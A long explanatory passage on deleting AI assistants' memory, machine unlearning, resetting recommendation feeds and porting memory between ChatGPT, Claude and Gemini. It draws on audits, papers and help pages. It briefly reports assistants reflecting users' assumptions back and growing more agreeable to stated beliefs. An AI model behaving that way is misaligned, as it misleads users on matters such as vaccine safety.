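Companies' controls mostly act on one kind of record at a time. To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information. They must then check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps for other copies. Ohrimenko points out that users cannot delete a single ChatGPT message, so to remove one remark they must delete the whole conversation.

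Help pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, together with TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*, describe what several of the controls do:

| Action | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, though mentions become rarer | The original source |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | The chat | Saved memories and saved files |
| ChatGPT: "Delete and turn off memory" | Remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats |
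| ChatGPT: disconnect an app | Future access to the app | Chats that already used its content |
| Claude: pause memory | Nothing, but Claude stops using the memories | All stored memories |
| Claude: reset memory | All stored memories, including those for projects | Not stated |
| Gemini: delete a shared chat | The chat | Its public link |

The most convenient option often removes the least information. Someone who selects "Don't mention this again" will probably hear less about the subject, and could easily conclude that the information has been deleted. Claude's memory is easier to inspect, because Anthropic lets users read, edit or delete its topic files one by one.

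Deleted data also takes time to leave a company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, such as a court order, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's identity. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

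Anthropic sets the same 30-day limit for deleted chats, but its *How long do you store my data?* lists several longer periods. If a user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. It may keep chats for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, and it may keep those systems' scores for up to seven. Google's exceptions are less clear. Gemini users can delete their activity, but Google (2026) notes that the activity settings do not control its use of chats to create anonymized data. Google (2024) stated in an older version of its privacy page that it kept chats seen by human reviewers even after users deleted them.

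Most of these leftover copies matter more for privacy than for influence, because a log that is never given to a model cannot change its next answer. Ohrimenko therefore counts a message as deleted once the model can no longer receive it as context, even if the company keeps a copy. This is enough for a user who only wants the assistant to stop returning to an old opinion, but a user worried about a data breach needs the copy destroyed.

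People can use these controls only if they know roughly where memory is stored, and many do not. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT. Some thought memory lasted for only one conversation and would open a new chat to clear it, so they would have no reason to look for a delete button. Others thought everything they typed became training data for the model, and they might not expect a delete button to work. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common these beliefs are, but both mistakes are easy to make when a product never displays its whole memory.

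### An audit of five assistants

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how well deletion works in commercial products. In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, and posed as two fictional people. In ordinary conversations they disclosed 83 personal details, from diet and job to illnesses and debts, without asking the assistant to remember any.

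They first deleted the chats but left the memory in place. They then counted how many of the details appeared in the memory settings, and how many the assistant could give when they asked about each one by name. Finally, they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Assistant | Details visible in settings | Details given when asked | Answers revealing a detail after full deletion | Same, averaged over all tests |
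|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% |

The first two columns show shares of the 83 details and the last two show shares of answers, so the two pairs are not directly comparable. The last column includes accounts that received the details in another way and questions that asked for them less directly.

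On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than users could see in their settings. This gap undermines deletion, because people cannot remove a note they do not know about. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the details in their settings. Claude's figures for direct questions and visible settings are equal, but they cover slightly different details. Across all the checks, Claude had 26 of the details, of which 21 were visible. Asking an assistant what it remembers is no substitute for looking in the settings, since Claude listed only five details in reply to that general question.

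All five products still disclosed some information after full deletion. When the researchers deleted ChatGPT's memory, its disclosure rate on direct questions fell only from 35.0% to 26.7%. Copilot's rate barely changed, from 24.8% to 23.8%, while Claude's fell from 10.1% to 0.6%. ChatGPT still disclosed details such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa.

Jarin and colleagues don't report testing any accounts that had never been given the facts, so some of these answers could be guesses. They tried to prevent this by inventing unusual details. A rare illness is hard to guess, but some of the other details that came back, such as having a partner or a promotion, are not. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, models that had never received the facts still got 32.5% and 35% of the answers right, as graded by a model. Jarin and colleagues could have measured the guessing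 and subtracted it by asking a few new accounts the same questions.

Guessing is an unlikely explanation for Copilot's results in the audit. After deletion, Copilot revealed a detail in 23.8% of answers in the first set of accounts, but in only 1.9% in a second set that had received the same details in a different way. Guesses should have been about as successful in both sets, so the higher rate more likely came from a deletion that had failed or was not yet complete. ChatGPT's rates were similar in the two sets, at 26.7% and 28.3%, so the same comparison cannot distinguish leftover memory from guesses.

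Another weakness is the wait of only two days. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete a chat and warns that memory changes take time to spread through its systems, so some of what ChatGPT disclosed after two days may have been gone a month later. Such a delay would still be a problem for a user who expects a deleted fact to disappear at once, but a much smaller one than permanent storage.

The audit used only two fictional people and one period of testing, so it is too small to rank the products reliably. Gemini's result is also hard to interpret because its option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers could delete only its chats. Still, the low figures for Claude suggest that a commercial assistant can remember a user's details and then forget nearly all of them on request.

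### When the data is in the model's weights

Everything so far concerns text that the company stores outside the model. If the company has also trained a model on a user's chats, the weights hold no separate record of those chats to delete, because each weight contributes to many answers. Anthropic does not use a deleted chat to train future models, but the chat's influence remains in any models already trained on it and in training runs under way.

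Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The sure way is to retrain the model, or the affected parts of it, without that data. For a large model, this takes far too much computation to repeat whenever someone deletes a chat. Other methods use less computation by estimating how the data affected the weights and adjusting them to compensate.

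Researchers often test these methods on TOFU, a collection of facts about 200 invented authors. They train a model on all the authors, make it unlearn some, and check that it can still answer questions about the rest but not about the ones it unlearned. Passing such a test does not prove that the information is gone. Ohrimenko cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which researchers could still extract supposedly forgotten data from models after approximate unlearning. In 2026, Jarin and colleagues described reliable removal as an open problem. They also quoted draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, which warns that a company may be unable to erase someone's data without retraining or deleting the model.

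Some newer research addresses the weights and the memory together, because an assistant can recover from one what a user has removed from the other. Saleh and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Wang and colleagues that suppresses information in both and invalidates the memories that depended on it. Another method, by Yao and colleagues, covers stored notes, compressed summaries, prompts and temporary caches, and uses records of where information came from to replay the assistant's work without the deleted item.

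For most users, the traces their data leaves in a model's weights matter more for privacy than for influence, because models sometimes memorize distinctive strings, such as a phone number, and can repeat them to strangers.

Deletion could become harder if companies change how assistants remember. Today's products can offer it because they store each user's memory as text. Jarin and colleagues point to research on neural memory, which stores what a model learns during use in the network's parameters. An assistant built that way would have no separate note about the Great Wall for the user to delete, so removing the remark would require unlearning.

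## Resetting a recommendation profile

A feed's profile may have no readable entry for an interest, so someone who watched diet videos for a year and now wants to stop may be unable to delete "diets" from it. Platforms therefore offer a reset, which returns the profile to that of a new user but keeps the account. They also offer smaller corrections, such as a "Not interested" button on a single video.

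### What the reset controls do

TikTok calls its reset a refresh. Grover and Wang, two TikTok executives, write that after a refresh people see their For You feed "as if they just signed up for TikTok". The refresh does not affect the accounts they follow or the settings they have chosen, such as hashtag filters. According to *Reset your algorithm*, a guide from the Irish internet safety site Webwise, TikTok first shows the user some popular content and then builds new recommendations from their reactions.

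Instagram's recommendation reset covers Explore, Reels and the main feed. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) explains that users can review the accounts they follow during the reset and unfollow any they no longer want. Personalization then starts again. The reset does not delete the user's data, as Fortune (2024) reported.

YouTube's help pages describe several steps for resetting recommendations instead of a single reset. Users can delete their watch and search history, and *View, delete or turn watch history on or off* says that future recommendations will not draw on the deleted videos. But *Manage your recommendations & search results* lists other signals, including liked videos, "Not interested" feedback and activity elsewhere in the user's Google account. Users have to clear each of these separately.

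| Control | What it clears | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: refresh the For You feed | Recommendations based on past activity | Followed accounts, chosen settings |
| Instagram: reset suggested content | Suggestions in Explore, Reels and the main feed | Followed accounts, ads, stored data |
| Snapchat: reset suggested content | Most signals used to personalize public content | Some effects of follows, blocks and dislikes; tailoring by demographic group |
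| YouTube: delete watch history | The deleted videos as a basis for recommendations | Likes, "Not interested" feedback, other Google activity |

YouTube also lets people turn off their watch history. If they delete the old history as well, the recommendations on the homepage disappear. This goes further than a reset, because after a reset, the profile starts to fill up again with the next video.

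### What stays after a reset

Followed accounts keep posting after a reset, so a user who followed thirty diet accounts may have to unfollow them one by one.

A reset also doesn't change the user's location, which *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found strongly affects what TikTok recommends. The device can matter as well. According to an older Google help page, YouTube used the videos watched on a device to improve recommendations even when the viewer was signed out.

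A reset also leaves in place what the system has learned from other people. Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a leaflet about TikTok, lists content enjoyed by people with similar interests among the signals that shape the feed. Using this signal to choose recommendations is called collaborative filtering. If someone watches two running videos just after a reset, and many earlier viewers of those videos also watched diet videos, the system may recommend a diet video next, even if it no longer uses anything from this user's past. The link between running and diets came from other users, and no individual can clear it.

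A reset can remove information the user would rather keep. Instagram's reset also erases earlier "Not interested" marks, according to the technology blog TechWiser, and users cannot undo it. A person who had spent months rejecting diet videos would lose those rejections.

A reset is hard to judge from the new feed alone. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* compared automated accounts that behaved identically at the same time and found that the hashtags in their feeds were only 10% similar on average. A feed can therefore look completely different after a reset simply because TikTok's recommendations vary so much. As with deletion, a fair test needs matched accounts for comparison.

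### Audits of YouTube's controls

Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, ran the first large test with real users. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Clicking the button activated one of four YouTube controls, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. In a control group, it did nothing (Popular Science, *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*).

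YouTube's controls had modest effects. Screen Rant reported that "Don't recommend channel" reduced unwanted recommendations by 43% and "Dislike" by only 12%. In the accompanying survey, 39.3% of participants saw no change in their recommendations after using the controls, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got much larger effects from automated accounts. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then repeated a single action 40 times to get rid of the topic. Watching had raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. The actions changed that share as follows, averaged over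 the four topics:

| Action | Change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete a video from the watch history | −77% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike a video already watched | −45% |
| Watch a video from a neutral news outlet | −38% |
| Dislike a recommended video | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

Deleting the history comes closest to a reset, since each account removed about as many videos as it had watched. Alt-right and left-wing videos then disappeared from the homepage, and right-wing videos fell from 24% of recommendations to 4%. Antitheist videos fell only from 32% to 24%, which was not statistically significant. Each percentage is based on 50 recommendations, ten from each of five accounts, so the difference between topics may be partly due to chance. Still, an empty watch history may not always produce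 a new user's homepage.

The main difference between the two studies is that Liu and colleagues used automated accounts, which repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing more about it. Mozilla's volunteers could press the button on any video and then keep watching similar ones, which would weaken its effect. Mozilla also looked for videos similar to the rejected one, while Liu and colleagues counted everything on the topic. Liu and colleagues' results show what a persistent user could achieve, and Mozilla's are closer to what ordinary users get.

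Ordinary users may also miss the best control, the "Not interested" button. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, about 44% did not know it existed. People who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective, although it did less in the experiment. It reliably removed the chosen channel but left other channels on the same topic.

None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a video. The researchers always checked these beside the same video, which was about the unwanted topic, so YouTube was probably basing them more on that video than on the account's history.

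*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts to test how recommendations respond when a user's viewing changes. The accounts copied the viewing histories of real people who watched a lot of far-right news, then switched to moderate news without using any reset button. Far-right suggestions beside the videos almost disappeared within about 30 moderate videos, whether the account had copied 30 videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history. A user who has already changed their viewing can therefore mostly clear the suggestions beside videos without a reset, but a long history still affects the homepage.

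### What happens when a TikTok user goes back

A user who has rejected a topic may later give in and watch it again. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how TikTok's app responds to this. They recorded the data that the app sent while one account watched videos, then replayed it from new accounts. This gave them several accounts with the same viewing history, which they could then treat differently.

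Each original account searched for one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching only those on the topic. Cooking made up 44.5% of the feed for the cooking account, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

The next step was to try to remove the topic from the copied accounts' feeds. In a first test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no such history. Across 15 further runs on the three topics, "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five. But to find the option,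 TikTok users have to press and hold on a video or open the "Share" menu.

After rejecting the topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again, while matching accounts continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if the account that resumed watching then saw significantly more of the topic than its match. This happened in 11 of 15 runs when the accounts had rejected the topic by skipping videos, and in 5 of 15 when they had used "Not interested".

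A relapse does not prove that TikTok had stored the old interest. An account that had never watched cooking videos would also see more of them once it started watching them, and the experiment had no such account for comparison. Explicit rejections did seem to have some lasting effect, since relapses were rarer after them. Part of the reason may be that these accounts saw so few videos on the topic that they had little chance to start watching them again.

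There appears to be no independent audit of a full reset on any of these platforms. Kaplan and colleagues mention TikTok's refresh but did not test it. Liu and colleagues cleared all YouTube activity from their accounts after each run, but did not check whether the cleared accounts then received the same recommendations as new ones. Researchers could use the copying method to test this by resetting one copy of an account, leaving another alone, and comparing both with a new account. Until then, the claim that a reset feed matches a new user's is supported only by the companies' own descriptions.

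### How a reset profile fills up again

Even a perfect reset may not last. Suppose that a feed estimates what share of a user's clicks will go to diet videos. After a reset it starts at 50%, and it gives this starting guess the weight of 20 clicks. The user now chooses diet videos 70% of the time. After n new clicks, the estimate is

estimate = (20 × 0.5 + n × 0.7) / (20 + n)

This gives 60% after 20 clicks, 66% after 80 and 69% after 380, and further clicks bring it closer to 70%. The reset worked as promised, because the system used nothing from the old profile. But the user's taste had changed, and the new clicks reflected it. If a year of recommendations created that taste, the user's clicks have restored the influence that the company removed from its records.

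A reset is much more useful to someone whose interests have already changed, because it gives them a suitable feed much sooner. Suppose an old profile with the weight of 200 clicks predicts that a user will choose diet videos 70% of the time, but the user now chooses them only 30% of the time. After 80 more clicks, the old profile would still predict 59%, while a reset profile would predict 34%.

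The calculation treats the user's taste as fixed, but people can only click on what a feed shows them. For a while after a reset, the user sees a wider mix and may discover something they like better than diet videos. Or a few early clicks on diet videos may bring more of them and renew the interest. The same reset could lead to either result because recommendations and taste affect each other.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the influence of users' own choices from that of recommendations for political videos on YouTube. Four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then kept copying that person, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the gap was largest for people who had watched the most far-right content. This suggests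 that people's own choices would do much to rebuild a partisan profile after a reset. However, the experiment cannot show where those choices came from, and recommendations from earlier years may have helped form preferences that the researchers counted as the user's own.

### Do people drift back when they consume less?

The relearning example assumes that a changed taste stays changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead assumes that people tend to return to a baseline opinion when recommendations stop pulling them away. It bases this assumption on hedonic adaptation, the psychological idea that people drift back to a baseline after a temporary change.

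Their model describes an opinion as a number between −1 and 1. Let x₀ be the person's original opinion, x their current one and u the position of the recommended content. Leaving other people aside, the next opinion is

after a click: αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

without a click: (αx₀ + βx) / (α + β)

The weights α and β set how strongly the original and the current opinion count, and the model requires α to be at least as large as β. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, values from one of the simulations, a person who starts at 0, sees only content at 1 and clicks every time ends up with an opinion of 0.625. If they then stop clicking, their opinion falls to 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04 in the next three steps.

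A "reactive" user in this model becomes less likely to click in future whenever their opinion has drifted too far from where it started. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would push the opinion past the user's limit, the probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. The opinion then returns to its starting point, provided nobody else influences the user.

This result changes in the full model, which uses the average opinion of the people around the user in place of the user's own current opinion. If the friends in the example keep clicking, their opinions settle at 0.625, and a user who listens only to them stays at 0.25 even after giving up all recommendations. The feed still influences the user through other people, and resetting the user's own profile would not change that.

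Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also ask when users are better off clicking less. Their users value both the content and staying close to their original opinion. Those who care enough about staying close to it do better by cutting back, even over a short period. But the rule only lowers the probability of clicking, so in the long run it amounts to giving up recommendations altogether.

People return to their original opinion in the model because the equations assume that x₀ influences the person's opinion at every step, however long the exposure lasted. The proofs and simulations show what follows from this assumption but do not test it on people. If the baseline itself moved during a year of diet videos, stopping would leave the person near their new opinion. The model also assumes that users know what they originally thought and notice how far they have moved. Ines could not follow the rule,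 because she cannot tell which of her views on housing came from her assistant.

If a user's tastes drift back during time away from the feed, it helps to wait a while before resetting it, so that the first new clicks reflect the older taste. If they don't drift back, waiting doesn't help, and the user would have to deliberately choose different videos after the reset. Experiments that switch people's feed algorithms on and off, including one on X, offer some evidence on whether tastes drift back.

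## Switching to another provider

A reset clears a user's profile but leaves them with the same company. They may want to switch because they dislike how that company handles their data or find another assistant more accurate, but a new assistant has no information about them. Portability lets users take their data from one provider and use it at another. This data can make the new assistant useful on the first day, but it can also carry over the old one's mistakes.

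### Why a history keeps people where they are

A switching cost is the time, money and convenience a customer loses by changing supplier. In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explain that switching costs give a company power over its existing customers. Companies therefore compete hard for new customers, often with low introductory prices, and can treat them worse later. If an assistant is free, the worse treatment might be more advertising or weaker privacy terms.

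An assistant's memory is an unusual switching cost because it grows with use and also improves the product. *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, 2023) distinguishes two ways a company can learn from data. Across-user learning pools many customers' data to improve the product for everyone, while within-user learning uses one customer's history to improve the product for that customer. A user who switches to a rival assistant benefits immediately from what the rival company has learned from others, but the company doesn't yet have that user's history to learn from.

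A simple calculation shows when this keeps someone from leaving. Let b be how much better the new assistant would be if both had the same history, h the value that the history adds, p the share of that value that carries over, and c the trouble of moving. Switching pays if

b > (1 − p) × h + c

Suppose the new assistant is better by 3 (b), the value that could carry over is 4 (h), and the trouble of switching is 1 (c). If nothing carries over, the new assistant would have to be better by more than 5, so the user stays. This user is locked in, which means they stay because leaving is too hard and not because the product is better. If three quarters of the value carries over, the new assistant only has to be better by more than 2, so the user leaves.

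*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) reports a Spotify experiment that gives some evidence on the size of h for recommendations. One group received podcast recommendations based on their music history, and another received podcasts popular with people in their demographic group. The first group streamed 28.9% more podcasts, although each person's listening was 11.5% less varied on average. Music history helped with recommending podcasts, which suggests that such data can be valuable outside the service that collected it.

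Search history seems to add less. Hema Yoganarasimhan, in *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning* (2020), used people's past searches and clicks to re-rank a large search engine's results and estimated that this would raise clicks on the top result by 3.5%. Longer histories helped more. Neither study measured whether people stayed with a service because of their history.

The market for assistants has shifted despite lock-in. During 2025, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 86.6% to 64.6%, while Gemini's rose from 5.3% to 22%, according to Similarweb figures in PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* (2026). But these figures include new users and people who use both products, so they don't show how many people left ChatGPT. Long-time users with large histories may have been the least likely to leave.

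### Moving from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini

Suppose Ines has discussed the news with ChatGPT for two years and wants to switch to another provider. She can start by requesting an export in the settings. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, this can take up to seven days, and the download link expires after 24 hours. She receives a ZIP file with her chats and "other relevant account data". OpenAI does not specify whether this includes ChatGPT's memory of her. Users on ChatGPT Business or Enterprise plans cannot export anything from the settings.

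Ines would lose a lot even if she only moved to a second ChatGPT account. She could upload her exported chats to a new conversation for ChatGPT to consult, but this would not restore them as separate chats. Her memories, custom instructions and GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT) would not carry over either, according to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*.

To move to Claude, Ines pastes a prompt from Anthropic into ChatGPT to request everything ChatGPT has stored or learned about her, with dates and in her own words where possible. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not summarize, group, or omit any entries." She pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries that she can review. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal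 details unrelated to work. If Ines later leaves Claude, she can copy her memory from the settings or ask Claude to write it out verbatim.

Gemini can import both memory and chats. For memory, Ines again pastes a prompt into ChatGPT and brings back the answer, but Google's prompt is a request to "sum up what you know about me", as 9to5Google reported. For chats, she uploads the ZIP file. She can upload five files a day, each up to 5 GB, and the import may take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. She can then search, continue or delete her old chats. Only the text transfers, not project files or the images and files made in the old app, according to Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*.

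| Tool | What it moves | What it can leave behind | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT export | Chats and some account data | Memories, instructions and GPTs, if the user moves to another ChatGPT account | Personal and some university accounts |
| Claude memory import | Memories listed by the old assistant | Full chats, details unrelated to work | All plans, on the web and desktop app |
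| Gemini memory import | A summary by the old assistant | Full chats, anything the summary omits | Adults with personal accounts, in supported regions |
| Gemini chat import | Text of old chats | Images, generated files, project files | Adults with personal accounts, in supported regions |

OpenAI and Anthropic list no regional limits on these tools. When Google's *Make the switch* announced its imports in March 2026, they were unavailable in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). PPC Land reported that Google announced them for the UK on April 29, and heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* reported an announcement for Germany. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* described a wider European launch over the following weeks. None of these reports mentions Switzerland, so Swiss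 users may need to check their settings for the option. Google promoted both kinds of import again in November in *ICYMI* (2026).

Both memory imports rely on the old assistant to list what it has stored. It may list only a few of those details, as Claude did in the audit by Jarin and colleagues. In its prompt, Anthropic asks the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete, but that confirmation may be wrong too. Ines should compare the list with the memory shown in ChatGPT's settings, though that may also be incomplete.

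Leaving a feed is harder. The numbers that represent a user's interests work only with the model that produced them, so another company could not use them directly. It could use a list of the videos the user watched or the posts they liked, if it could match them to its own content. The people the user follows may also not be on the new service.

### Common formats and user-held stores

Copying text between two chat windows is a makeshift way to switch. The Data Transfer Initiative, which works with technology companies on moving personal data, has published a common format for exported conversations so that one assistant can read what another exported. The format covers messages, context and metadata such as dates. The organization's *AI & Data Portability* also sets out principles for what people should be able to take with them, which includes the personal data a service uses to customize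 its answers but not the model's weights or training data.

The organization started with conversations because they are easy to put into a standard format. It warned in *future of AI portability* (2025) that different models may draw different inferences from the same data. A standard can therefore ensure that Ines's chats arrive intact, but not that the new assistant will draw the same conclusions about her as the old one did.

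A format is also useful only if companies adopt it. Europe's GDPR already provides for direct transfers between companies, but *A turning point for AI portability* says such transfers remain rare. The companies with the most personal data have the least reason to make it portable. A company trying to win users from a rival has more reason to build an import tool than an export tool, but the import tool won't work without the rival's export.

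Another approach is to keep memory outside the assistants. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a workshop organized with Amazon's cloud division and the Gates and Mozilla foundations, describes such a system, called the Human Context Protocol. The user has one store of personal information, and different assistants request parts of it. It works in three stages:

1. With the user's permission, the system records facts, preferences and goals, along with where each came from.
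2. It merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and keeps what the user stated separate from what a model inferred.
3. When an assistant asks for information, it checks what the user has allowed and returns only what the task requires. It also logs the request.

In the workshop's example, a student called Alice moves from one mathematics app to another. She lets the new app see only her level in each topic and how she likes to learn. The new app can then start at the right level on the first day, and it adds her later progress to the same profile. Alice's scores, such as 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems, are the old app's interpretation of her. Carrying that interpretation over is the whole benefit here, and a new test could quickly correct it if it were wrong.

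Similar earlier systems let people keep their data in personal online stores called pods, but these were often difficult to host and few services worked with them. The workshop report argues that language models make the idea more practical, because people can describe their preferences in ordinary words and models can read them. This saves users some work, but the companies that run popular assistants would still have to connect to a store they do not control. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) also propose a memory hub that the user chooses, and they consider market incentives the main challenge.

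In *Memory Belongs to the User* (2026), Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia propose something simpler, a set of plain files that users can keep on their own computers and read offline. Their *Portable Memory* format preserves even the fields that a new assistant can't interpret, so that a later one can still use them. This protects against accidental loss, but it also preserves every mistaken inference unless the user removes it.

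### Privacy and security

An export can contain years of remarks about health, money and other people. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, released a tool called Selective Memory in October 2026 to help users choose what to take. It reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and flags possibly sensitive conversations by searching for keywords and patterns. The user decides what to keep or black out, and the tool produces a new file. The tool runs entirely on the user's device.

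The tool is a demonstration with clear limits. Users must install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026). A keyword search can also miss a revealing remark that contains no obvious keyword, such as Ohrimenko's example about running beside the Seine. The tool searches for sensitive information, not influence, so Ines's conversations about housing might pass every privacy check and still carry over the old assistant's slant.

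Lena Slachmuijlder, who wrote the Tech and Social Cohesion article, describes a more serious danger, that soldiers at a checkpoint in a conflict zone could read an exported chat history on someone's phone. What counts as sensitive also varies by place, and a person's ethnicity or attendance at a protest may be more sensitive than their bank balance. Slachmuijlder suggests that local groups adapt the tool's rules and that assistants offer an option to remember nothing. For some people, the safest choice is not to export their chats at all.

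The company receiving the data may also misuse it or store it badly. The Data Transfer Initiative addresses this with a trust registry that vets companies before they can receive direct transfers. The registry would not protect someone who pastes a memory list into an unvetted app. The organization also points to people who have given OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to their files and passwords. It recommends converting exported archives on the user's own device so that the agent never needs those passwords. This is a reason to offer safe, official ways to move data, since people who want the benefits may otherwise choose unsafe ones.

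A legitimate new provider can also use the data in ways the user did not expect. According to Google's help page in April 2026, Google used imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. By November, users could save their Gemini chats without allowing this, according to Android Central's *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline* (2026). It is safer to check that setting before importing old chats, because removing data from a model after training is very difficult.

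A single store for all of someone's personal information would attract thieves. To reduce this risk, the Human Context Protocol would give each app only the information it needs and let users withdraw access at any time. Withdrawing access stops an app from reading the store again, but the app may already have used the information in its replies and notes. The workshop report leaves open how a withdrawal should spread to other connected tools. A careful design would track what each app derived from the store, as Ohrimenko's system does for messages.

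### A profile that says its user distrusts vaccines

In an invented case, Nora's baby had a fever after a vaccination, and that evening Nora told her AI assistant that she no longer trusted vaccines. The assistant saved a note, "User distrusts vaccines". A doctor later reassured her, and the baby had the remaining doses. Nora mentioned this to the assistant in passing, but it never updated the note. Now she is moving to a new assistant and wants to ask whether her child should have a flu vaccine.

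If she moves her memory with a prompt, the remark goes through several rewrites. With D for the original chats, T for the text that the old assistant writes out and M for the new assistant's memory:

T = Report_old(Extract_old(D))

M = Extract_new(T)

The old assistant reduces the chats to notes and reports them, and the new assistant extracts its own notes from that report. The new assistant receives the details about the fever and the doctor's reassurance only if the old one included them. Asking for a summary could make this worse, because the old assistant might turn one remark into "skeptical of mainstream medicine". Anthropic's request for exact entries and dates is better, because Nora could at least see that the note is two years old. But an exact copy would repeat any error the old assistant made when it saved the note.

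The new assistant might then emphasize side effects or treat Nora's doubts as reasonable before she has expressed any. The two assistants would share a source, but she could easily take the new one's answer as a second opinion because it comes from another company's model. PPC Land warns of "epistemic lock-in", in which an assistant keeps reflecting a user's assumptions back, and points out that Gemini would inherit those assumptions along with an imported history.

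Nora has three main options:

| What she moves | What the new assistant learns | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chats | The fever, her doubts, the later doses and the old assistant's replies | The context is there | It may again keep the doubt and drop the rest |
| An edited summary | What she chooses to tell it | She can correct or remove the note | She may miss an error or agree with one |
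| Nothing | Nothing | The old profile cannot influence its answers | She loses useful facts and has to repeat them |

With Nora's raw chats, the new assistant can form its own view of her. It may lose that chance if it turns the chats into notes, which Bensal and colleagues found can mislead a model more than the full conversation does. The chats also contain the old assistant's replies, some of which it may have written to suit a person who distrusts vaccines, and they expose her family's medical details to another company.

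If Nora can edit the summary, she can replace the note with "Worried after a fever; child has since had all recommended doses." The new note is shorter than the chats and more accurate than the original. But editing fixes only the errors that users recognize. Someone who does distrust vaccines, perhaps because the old assistant kept agreeing with them, would see nothing to correct.

The Human Context Protocol separates stated facts from inferences, which would help only partly. Nora did say she distrusted vaccines, so a system could correctly label the note as something she stated. The note's date and her later vaccinations matter more than the label. A user's stated beliefs can also make a model more agreeable, as the Great Wall note did.

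Moving nothing gives Nora the cleanest start, but it may not last. If she still expresses doubts, the new assistant will soon save a similar note. She would also have to repeat useful facts, such as her child's allergies. If she moved her notes to Claude, it might drop both the vaccine note and the allergies, because it keeps health topics out of memory unless the user switches them on.

For most people, a mixed approach seems best. Nora could keep the full export on her own computer as a record of what the old assistant told her, and give the new assistant only her allergies, current projects and instructions about how she likes answers written. She would leave out her opinions and any guesses about her personality. If the new assistant needs to know an opinion, she can state it then.

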